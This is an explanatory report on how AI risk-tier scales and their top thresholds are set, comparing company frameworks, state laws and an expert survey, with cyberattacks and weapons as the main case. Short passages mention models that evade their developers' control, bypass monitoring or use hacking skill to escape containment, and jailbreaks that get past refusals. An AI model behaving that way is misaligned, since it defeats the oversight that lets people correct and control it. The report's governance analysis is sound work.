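# Impact levels for AI: how thresholds for the most restricted tier are set, with cyberattacks and weapons as the extreme case

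## What an impact-level scale is

An impact-level scale is a set of ranked classes that a company or government uses to sort AI systems by the damage they could do. Each class has restrictions set in advance. The classes may be called tiers, levels or risk categories, and this report calls the most restricted one the top tier. Systems are most often placed there because they can carry out cyberattacks or help people make weapons.

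An impact-level scale sorts AI systems into tiers set in advance, each with criteria for which systems belong in it and restrictions that apply to them. The restrictions can range from publishing a description of the model to halting its development. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, convened people from government, industry, universities and civil society to sketch a common standard. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), the memo from that meeting, defines risk tiers as "categories based on expected harm that specify in advance which mitigations and responses" a developer will apply at each level of risk.

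Setting tiers in advance makes a company decide how much danger is too much before it has a finished model ready to ship. It also lets outsiders see how much risk the company means to accept. The memo's sample scale has four tiers: acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. Caputo and colleagues leave the number of tiers and the cut-offs open, because both depend on how much risk a society will bear. They add that nobody has settled how a society should decide this, and that AI companies are deciding it for now.

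### Sorting by use, by capability and by expected harm

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts systems mainly by how people use them. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring, as an unacceptable risk. It sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Limited-risk uses must be disclosed, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and the Act puts almost no requirements on minimal-risk uses. One language model can therefore fall into several classes, because one firm may use it to rank job candidates and another to tidy up meeting notes.

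Sorting by use works poorly for cyberattacks and weapons. No developer sells a model for making nerve agents, and a customer who wants one for that purpose will not say so. A model uses the same skill to find a flaw in a program whether the user means to repair it or exploit it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody can fully list the capabilities, uses and risks of a general-purpose system, and recommends tiers of safety measures tied to capability instead. The AI Act itself has separate rules for general-purpose models.

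AI models can also develop new abilities that nobody designed. In remarks for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared this to a car industry in which any new car model might suddenly gain a dangerous power, such as supersonic speed. A regulator who classified those cars by intended use would miss the danger, because they would all be classed as family transport.

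The remaining options are to sort models by what they can do, as most company frameworks do, or by the harm to expect once people have access to them. Expected harm can easily rise while a model's capabilities stay the same. For example, someone may discover a new jailbreak, a trick for getting past the model's refusals, after its release. Caputo and colleagues would then have the developer reassess the model and, if it has moved up a tier, add protections until it comes back down.

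Capability is easier to measure than expected harm, because a developer can set a model a task and see whether it succeeds without estimating how many criminals would want to use it. But a failed test shows only that the testers did not get the model to do the task, so test results set a lower limit on its abilities. A model with uneven skills can also be dangerous in an area that no test covered. Caputo and colleagues therefore prefer numerical estimates of expected harm wherever the data allow them. Where the data do not, their memo falls back first on a set of representative harm scenarios, and then on a scale based on capability alone.

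The memo gives cybersecurity as an example of a field where numbers might work, because it has a long record of attacks and existing channels for reporting them. The memo also predicts that AI will break into weak systems before strong ones, so that small harms give warning of large ones. They can do so only if capabilities rise slowly enough for incident reports to arrive before the large harms occur. For an AI system that escapes its developers' control, the memo finds no good way yet to put a number on the severity, because the possible outcomes vary so widely.

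### Dual-use capabilities

A capability is dual-use if it has both legitimate and harmful uses. The best-known official definition for AI is in *Executive Order 14110*, which US President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and works across many contexts. The model must also show, or be easy to modify to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", to the national economy or to public health.

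The order gives three examples of such tasks. The first is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The second is "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against many kinds of target. The third is evading human control by deception.

A model meets this definition even if its developer has added technical safeguards against misuse. Judging the model by what it could do without those safeguards makes sense if someone might steal it or a user might break them. The definition's weak point is its use of "substantially" and "powerful", which leave unclear how much help to a would-be poisoner is enough to qualify.

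President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order's partial successor, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which directs agencies to identify "covered frontier models" through classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The newer order also sorts models by capability, but it considers only cyber capabilities, and companies take part voluntarily.

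### The terms that scales use

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened. It can be expressed as a number of deaths, a sum of money or a description of the outcome. An attack that shuts down a region's hospitals for a month is more severe than one that takes a shop's website offline. Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens over some period, such as 1% per year. In the simplest case, expected harm is severity multiplied by likelihood, so a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths is ten expected deaths.

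Caputo and colleagues use invented figures to illustrate how likelihood and severity combine. An 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable. Setting such cut-offs requires first deciding how much worse one harm is than the other. For a single limit on expected harm to produce all four verdicts, the serious harm must count for more than 17 times the insignificant one (0.85 ÷ 0.05) and less than 95 times (0.95 ÷ 0.01). A catastrophe with thousands of deaths is surely more than 95 times as bad as a nuisance, so its tolerable chance would have to be far below 1%.

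A threat scenario describes, step by step, how a person or a model could cause a particular harm, for example by choosing, obtaining, growing and releasing a pathogen. People who design impact-level scales use these scenarios to work out which abilities matter.

Uplift is how much a model increases someone's chance of causing harm, compared with working without it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) describes a sample test in which trained biologists write instructions for developing a dangerous agent, some using only a search engine and others using a search engine and a GPT model. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates.

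The baseline is what the model is compared against, which in this test is the search engine alone. The choice of baseline can decide the result. If each new model were compared only with the one before, many small steps could add up to a large danger without any single model showing much uplift. Developers guard against this by keeping the baseline fixed. OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures help to novices with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) used sources such as search engines and textbooks as its baseline. It expressly excluded other companies' language models, because a rival's dangerous product would not justify releasing another.

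A threshold is the line between one tier and the next, and there are three kinds:

| Kind of threshold | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | An ability that moves a model into a higher tier | The model can help a novice make a known biological weapon. |
| Risk threshold | A limit on the probability of a harm of given severity | The yearly chance that the model contributes to an attack with 1,000 deaths must stay below one in 10,000. |
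| Compute threshold | A limit on the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training | The rule covers any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. |

The figure for the risk threshold is made up, and no company or government has to meet it. Test scores are usually treated as evidence of whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI, for instance, sets "indicative thresholds" on its automated tests. A model that passes one may have reached the capability, so OpenAI's staff then investigate whether it has.

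Safeguards are measures that keep a capability from causing harm, such as refusals, limits on access, and security against theft of the model's weights (the parameters, which are enough to run it). Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer has applied these safeguards. Suppose a model is able to explain how to culture a pathogen but refuses in 999 of 1,000 attempts to trick it into doing so. The refusals leave a small residual risk without reducing the model's capability.

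### From biosafety levels to High and Critical

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have long used a scale like this. The US biosafety levels run from 1, for organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill, to 4, for agents such as the Ebola virus, and the precautions get stricter at each level. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on them in the policy it published in September 2023.

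ASL-1 was for systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models that show early signs of danger. For example, a model might give information about biological weapons that a search engine would not turn up, but get it wrong too often to be useful. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse over the baseline, or if it showed a limited ability to act on its own. If a model had the dangerous capability that defined a level, Anthropic would not go on training or deploying it until that level's safeguards were in place.

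Anthropic acknowledged from the start that the analogy with biosafety is imperfect. The highest biosafety levels are for pathogens that people have already studied, while the upper AI levels were for systems that nobody had yet built. Anthropic therefore did not define ASL-4, but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a scale of low, medium, high and critical, which it applied separately to cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. It planned to score every model twice in each category, before and after safeguards. It would release a model to the public only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards, and develop it further only if it scored high or lower. OpenAI called its estimates of the levels speculative.

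In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the scale to two levels, High and Critical, dropping Low and Medium because they had played no practical part in its decisions. High now covers capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical covers those that bring "a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm", meaning one without a ready precedent. OpenAI also stopped scoring models after safeguards. Under the older version, good safeguards could lower a model's score. Now a High model stays High, and OpenAI has to judge whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. Critical models also need safeguards during development.

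Anthropic has moved away from its original scale. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define each level before reaching it, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The company now uses ASLs only as names for the safeguards on existing models. A pathogen can have one biosafety level, but a language model may be expert at breaking into computer systems and poor at chemistry, so a single level for both will be wrong for one of them. OpenAI avoids that problem by grading each field separately, though someone must still decide where High ends and Critical begins.

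The general idea has still spread. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's first, and these have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top tier of its cyber scale. With suitable tools, the model can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the people who could fix them) in many hardened targets (systems with professional-grade protection).

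OpenAI defined the Critical level, judged that its model met the definition, and released the model with stronger protections. Another developer with the same test results might have set a different threshold or interpreted the results differently. What evidence should put a system in the top tier?

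## How much harm counts as extreme

The designers of a scale have to decide how much harm its top tier should prevent before they weigh evidence about a model. Published thresholds for extreme harm range from just over 50 people killed or seriously injured to more than a million deaths. Most definitions also include a financial loss they treat as equally bad, ranging from $1 billion to hundreds of billions.

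### A five-level scale of severity

One of the most detailed scales comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

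The scale has five levels and covers ten kinds of harm. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the definitions in full. Four of the ten kinds are enough to show how it works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations | At most a contained breach of basic data |
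| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
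| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule | Total surveillance state |

If an event could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to rate it by the harm that reached the highest level. An attack that killed nobody but cost $200 billion would be catastrophic. The theft of two million people's personal data would be severe, the fourth of five levels, and so would an attack that killed 5,000 people. Criminals have stolen data on that scale many times, so even a familiar kind of cyberattack can be rated severe.

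In the money column, severe ends at $10 billion and catastrophic begins at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no level. Saeri and colleagues first set the catastrophic minimum at $10 billion, then found in pilot tests that some of the risks already do more damage than that every year. They raised the catastrophic minimum to $100 billion but left the severe maximum at $10 billion. An expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to round it up or down, and the published averages don't show how many did each.

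### The definition in state law

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. The final text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage such risks.

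The incident must also involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct:

- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a power company, the condition about oversight seems to exclude the attack from the definition, however much damage it does, because people are supervising the model. For weapons, it is enough that the model helped, so the definition applies if the gang gets expert help from it with a nerve agent.

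An earlier draft treated the two alike. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as it stood in July, when it covered any model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The draft set the threshold at more than 100 victims and let harm accumulate over a "scheme, or course of conduct". The final law halves that threshold, but it counts only harm from a single incident and no longer covers assistance with cyberattacks.

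A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage toward the money limit. Destroyed data may count, because property can be intangible. The law does not specify whether sales that a factory loses during an outage count, though lost sales make up a large part of the financial damage from many cyberattacks.

New York's RAISE Act originally defined a "critical harm" as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages, according to *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading of the bill. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's definition almost word for word, including its exclusion of share prices. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

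Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The bill used the same definition, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the enacted version as "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three states therefore use thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but this is weak evidence that the figures are right, because New York and Illinois largely copied California.

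### The definitions that companies use

OpenAI set a much higher bar for its own scale. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The first version, from 2023, used the same dollar figure but referred only to the death of, or severe harm to, "many individuals". OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with lesser harms.

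OpenAI now also has a lower threshold, set in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties. The document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. An incident with 60 deaths would therefore be covered, though it would fall far below the company's own definition of severe harm. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

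The two documents nevertheless describe the most dangerous cyber model in almost the same words, though OpenAI calls it Critical in one and Tier 3 in the other. The severity figure fell from thousands of deaths to 50, but the description barely changed. This suggests that the figures set the general scope of concern and that OpenAI chose the capability threshold on some other basis.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, changed its definition within months. In an August 2025 framework, xAI (2025) concentrated on requests that posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. In December, after California had enacted SB 53, xAI (2025) adopted the state's definition of catastrophic risk instead. The company's framework of June 2026 describes its main risk areas in words, such as attacks on systems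 of "infrastructural or national security importance", and attaches no death toll or sum of money to them.

### How many dollars equal one death

Each definition has one threshold for the number of people harmed and another for money, and meeting either is enough. Dividing the money by the number of people gives an implied exchange rate, which is $20 million per person for SB 53 ($1 billion ÷ 50) and $100,000 per death for the catastrophic level of the Delphi scale ($100 billion ÷ 1 million).

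| Definition | People | Money | Implied rate per person | Delphi level of the people | Delphi level of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million | Substantial | Severe |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 dead | More than $1 billion | $10 million | Severe | Severe |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million | Severe | Catastrophic |
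| Saeri and colleagues, top level | More than 1 million dead | $100 billion or more | $100,000 | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |

OpenAI's rate is approximate because the figures behind it are approximate. Dividing $100 billion by 1,000 people gives $100 million per person, as does dividing $300 billion by 3,000.

California's two limits fall in different levels of the Delphi scale, which rates 51 deaths as substantial and a loss of just over $1 billion as severe. Both would have been severe under the draft's figure of 100 people, so the mismatch comes from the decision to halve that number. The mismatch is wider for injuries, because an incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet California's definition, but the Delphi scale lists severe injuries without loss of life as minor.

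These rates determine whether an attack on property ranks with an attack on people, although no legislator or researcher proposed them as the price of a life. At California's rate, $100 billion is equivalent to 5,000 deaths. The Delphi scale equates the same sum with a million deaths, which makes its top level far easier to reach through financial damage than through deaths.

The dollar value per death also changes within the Delphi scale. Substantial harm starts at one casualty or $1 million, and severe harm at 100 deaths or $100 million, so both imply $1 million per death. At the catastrophic level, the figure falls to $100,000, and it would have been $10,000 under the original $10 billion floor. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different harms they describe at each level may not be equally bad. They suggest, for example, that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity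 to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The thresholds also cover different periods. The state laws count only the damage from one incident. The Delphi experts judged the harm a whole category of risk might do over five years, and the research team raised its money threshold because of damage that accumulates year by year. A thousand cyberattacks costing $100 million each could therefore add up to a catastrophe on the Delphi scale, even if none came near California's threshold.

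### How experts rated weapons and cyberattacks

The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one they divided 100 points among the five levels, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this first for a business-as-usual future, in which companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. These five risks had the highest average severity:

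| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm within five years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

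"Weapons and cyberattacks" means people using AI to build or use weapons, including malware, autonomous weapons and CBRN weapons. "Dangerous capabilities" includes many of the same harms, but also harm from accidents and from models acting against human wishes. Saeri and colleagues note that a model that helped make a biological weapon could belong in both categories.

The average scores don't show most of the difference between the risks, because they are calculated as if the five levels were equal steps. The minimum number of deaths rises from one at level 3 to 100 at level 4 and more than a million at level 5. False information scores almost as high as weapons on average, but the experts thought it much less likely to end in catastrophe.

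The experts then imagined that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, and their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%. The researchers deliberately kept the description of these efforts short, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

In a separate question, every expert chose three top concerns from all 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, ahead of power centralization at 23.5%. The share for weapons and cyberattacks was about twice the 12.5% expected if experts had chosen at random, though nearly three-quarters of them left it out.

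There are several reasons to be careful with the 21% figure. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom volunteered, and people who worry about AI are more likely to answer such a survey. The panelists also rated their own fields, where they may be especially worried. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. The experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, which matters most for a top tier.

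Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, with forecasters putting the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, according to Saeri and colleagues. The panel's 21% is 60 times the higher figure. But the tournaments used a much stricter definition of catastrophe. One required 800 million deaths, while the Delphi scale required one million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. The definitions must explain some of the gap, and differences between the two groups may explain some too, but nobody has asked both groups the same question to find out how much.

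The definition of catastrophe also makes the 21% hard to interpret. An expert could have been imagining a pandemic that kills two million people, or a wave of cyberattacks that costs $100 billion and kills no one. Saeri and colleagues suspect that some experts focused on money because it is easy to count. The figure is therefore evidence that the panel was seriously worried about these risks, but it doesn't estimate the chance that AI will help kill a million people.

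### Whether cyberattacks belong at the top

In the survey, competitive dynamics (the pressure on companies and states to release systems before they are safe) had the same average severity as the category of weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralization was only 0.02 points lower, and the confidence intervals for all three overlap. A scale that ranked AI risks purely by severity would have to include competitive dynamics and power centralization alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

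Company scales leave out risks such as power centralization and racing between developers mainly because the scales rate models. A tester can ask a model to break into a computer, but no test of a single model will show how hard its developer is racing against rivals. For the capabilities it tracks most closely, OpenAI requires a plausible path to severe harm and a way to test for the capability. The harm must also be impossible to cause in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or irreparable. Power centralization could plausibly count as irreparable, since entrenched rulers are hard to remove, but it would be hard to measure. Saeri and colleagues similarly argue that safeguards on models cannot fix problems caused by the structure of markets.

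That is a reasonable way to choose what to test, but it means the top tier of a model scale covers the worst harms that developers know how to trace to a model. These may not be the worst harms AI will cause.

The case for counting biological weapons as extreme is strong under any of these definitions. OpenAI writes that a new agent as lethal and contagious as the most dangerous known ones could cause millions of deaths, with few defences available. That would exceed every death threshold in the table, including the Delphi study's. For cyberattacks, OpenAI warns of "catastrophe" from hacking military or industrial systems but gives no number. The Delphi study combines cyberattacks and weapons in one category, so its 21% cannot show that cyberattacks alone deserve the same place as biological weapons.

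Investigators have traced few deaths to cyberattacks, although ransomware in hospitals can delay urgent treatment. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours. In 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate. The companies rebuilt their networks, and there were no confirmed deaths.

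NotPetya, one of the most destructive cyberattacks on record, caused ten times the financial damage set as California's threshold. That amount is exactly at the upper end of the Delphi study's severe level and at most a twentieth of the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's definition. Judged by size alone, the attack would therefore count as extreme under California law but fall well short of OpenAI's definition.

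The usual reply is that AI changes the scale and speed of attacks, so the past is a poor guide. A shortage of skilled people has limited how many targets anyone can attack at once. OpenAI warns that a model that removes this limit could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) states that frontier models can already give meaningful help with finding targets, developing exploits and running campaigns. It expects this to lower the barriers for less skilled attackers and speed up the work of well-funded ones.

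This argument is convincing for financial losses but weaker for deaths. Ten attacks the size of NotPetya in five years would cost $100 billion and reach the Delphi study's catastrophic level, though each would have to be judged separately under the state laws. More break-ins would cause more deaths only if some of them disabled systems that keep people alive, such as hospitals or water supplies, for longer than the backups last. Defenders can also use the same models to find and fix flaws first, so the extra damage depends on how quickly they install the fixes.

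Another argument for ranking cyber capability high does not depend on the damage of any particular attack. A model that can break into well-protected systems may also be able to escape the systems that contain it. OpenAI points out that a model able to act alone for long periods and bypass monitoring could undermine the company's control over every other risk. xAI observes that many accounts of AI escaping human control assume strong hacking skills. On this view, such a model belongs in the top tier because its developer might no longer be able to rely on the safeguards that limit its other capabilities.

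The case for putting cyberattacks in the top tier is weaker than the case for biological weapons if the tier is based on deaths, but it is good if large financial losses count or if the model could defeat its own safeguards. Each reason requires a different test. A developer concerned about financial losses needs to find out how many ordinary companies a model could attack at once, and at what cost. If the concern is deaths, the developer needs to test whether the model could disable a power grid or a hospital and keep it disabled. If the concern is safeguards, the developer needs to test attacks on its own network.

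## Working back from a harm to a capability

Nobody can test a model for a $1 billion loss. Testers can only set it tasks, so the people who design a scale have to work out which tasks matter. Most of them reason backwards from the harm:

1. Choose an outcome that society should not tolerate.
2. Write threat scenarios that lead to it.
3. Find the step in each scenario that stops most of the people who might try it today.
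4. Set the threshold at the ability to get them past that step.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes "outcome-based" thresholds of this kind as a link between capability thresholds and risk thresholds. Most companies state the final threshold as a capability, which is also a better indicator of danger than training compute.

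### Finding the obstacle

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), some analysts begin with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model might help someone cause it, while others begin with a model's abilities and ask how people might misuse them. Good threat modelling usually combines the two approaches, drawing on expert workshops, historical cases and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an attack as it unfolds. The finished scenario specifies the attacker's tasks, the abilities the attacker would use and any other tools needed.

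In its first framework, Meta (2025) started from outcomes because they change less than technology does. Each threat scenario described an essential part of the path to a catastrophe. If a model could not get an attacker through that part, Meta concluded that the catastrophe was still out of reach. If the model could, and safeguards did not solve the problem, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers further along the path. It would then write new scenarios around any it found and test the model again.

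Removing one obstacle to an attack often exposes another, so the search for obstacles has to continue. A model might teach a novice how to grow a pathogen, but the novice still needs a laboratory and the right materials. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) therefore recommends "bottleneck assessments", which test how much a model helps with separate stages of an attack, such as acquiring materials, troubleshooting protocols and releasing the weapon.

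Identifying an obstacle to a harm shows what would make the harm possible, but not how likely it is. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats a dangerous capability as a hazard, which leads to harm only if some event follows, such as the release of a pathogen. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into two parts, scenarios and estimates of likelihood and severity.

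### Which capabilities deserve a threshold

An analyst could write hundreds of scenarios, so designers also need a way to discard most of them. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes criteria for doing this. A "tripwire" is a capability that requires a developer to have strong safeguards, and to delay the model if they are not ready. Karnofsky wrote the paper as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

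A tripwire needs a plausible route from the capability to harm, and the capability should be one that might appear fairly soon. The safeguards should be difficult enough to need preparation, since a developer can adopt easy ones immediately. Without safeguards, there should be a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or at least a nontrivial chance of one costing more than $100 billion.

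The description must also be precise enough for testers to design a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. If a model did well, testers would have no harder test that could show it lacks the capability, so Karnofsky proposes that its developer act as though the model may well have it.

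He proposed six tripwires:

- advising a nonexpert on a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state build far more damaging ones
- making professional persuasion, such as political campaigning, much cheaper for the same effect
- raising a moderately resourced state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws
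- automating or greatly speeding up AI research

Karnofsky based the list on conversations with experts and rough damage estimates, and he calls it a sketch. He thought the case for the two cyber tripwires was probably weaker than for some of the others. The damage from past attacks is hard to add up, and the same models might help defenders as much as attackers.

### An attack on a power grid

Suppose a criminal group wants to black out a region and extort money from the utility. The harm to prevent is a loss of more than $1 billion, including losses to homes and businesses. If each customer without power costs the region $200 a day (an invented figure), a blackout affecting a million customers would have to last five days to reach that total. At the same rate, a six-hour blackout for 225,000 customers, about the number affected in Ukraine in 2015, would cost roughly $11 million. The group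 therefore has to keep the power off for days, which is much harder than switching it off.

In general terms, the group has to do four things:

- get into the utility's office computers
- reach the systems that control the grid
- understand the equipment well enough to cut the power
- keep it off while engineers work to restore it

Criminals break into office networks all the time, so that step is unlikely to stop a group with skilled hackers. If nobody in the group knows how power grids work, its main obstacle is probably the specialist knowledge needed to cause a long outage. The threshold is then set at the point where a model can supply that knowledge in a form the group can use. A model that only wrote better phishing emails would fall below the threshold, because it would help with something the group can already do.

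Grid engineers would have to check this reasoning. If they found that operators could always restore power by hand within a day, better software skills would not produce a five-day blackout. The designers would then have to drop the scenario or find another route to the same loss.

A complete threshold for this scenario has to settle several variables:

| Variable | What the threshold must state | Power-grid example |
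|---|---|---|
| Actor | Skills and resources | A criminal group with experienced hackers and no grid specialists |
| Target | What it is and how well protected | A regional utility with typical professional security |
| Kind of help | The obstacle that the model removes | Lack of specialist knowledge about grid control |
| Autonomy | How much the model does by itself | The model advises, and people direct the attack |
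| Cost and time | What the actor can spend | $1 million and six months |
| Baseline | What the actor could do otherwise | The same group using the tools of 2023 |
| Size of uplift | How much the model must improve the actor's chances | From almost no chance of success to a realistic one |

Published thresholds often don't specify how much uplift is too much. The Frontier Model Forum's biosafety brief found that its members all required uplift to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which left each company to judge the amount. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) defines a "substantial" increase as one that is more than detectable. But larger studies can detect smaller effects, so that definition depends partly on how many people the testers recruit.

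Anthropic was more specific in its 2025 threshold for weapons. It assumed attackers with a basic scientific education, funding and up to a year, and compared what they could achieve with AI to what they could achieve using online resources from 2023. Researchers who build numerical risk models have to be just as specific. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) fixes the attacker's level, the target and the type of attack for each scenario, then estimates the risk without AI before adding any uplift.

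### Changing the actor

The same blackout leads to a different threshold if someone else is planning it:

| Actor | What mainly stops them now | Ability that would mark the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A lone amateur | Almost every step | Carrying out most of the attack with little guidance |
| A criminal group with skilled hackers | Lack of grid expertise | Supplying that expertise |
| A state with its own grid specialists | The number of specialists | Letting one team attack many grids at once |

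The amateur needs the most help from the model, so a model would probably reach the criminal group's threshold before the amateur's. But many more people would become dangerous once a model could do the whole job for an amateur. A scale based only on amateurs would therefore lead to late warnings, and one based only on states would miss the growth in the number of possible attackers.

The Frontier Model Forum found that, for biological weapons, its members all agreed only on measuring help to people with little skill. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also had thresholds for help to experts. Karnofsky's broad cyber tripwire is about states and includes disabling critical infrastructure at scale. A single blackout causing $1 billion in damage would fall well short of his $10 billion minimum, though it would meet the dollar figure in California's law.

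### Changing the baseline

Suppose the criminal group would need 24 months to prepare its attack with the tools of 2023, eight months with the best model already available and six months with a new model. A developer has set its threshold at a saving of one year. The new model crosses the threshold when compared with the tools of 2023, because it saves 18 months, but not when compared with the best available model, because it saves only two months.

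The second comparison measures marginal risk relative to existing AI. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk at a chosen baseline, so a comparison with 2023 also measures marginal risk. Disputes about marginal risk are usually about which baseline to use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates a pre-AI baseline, which leaves out modern AI, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used.

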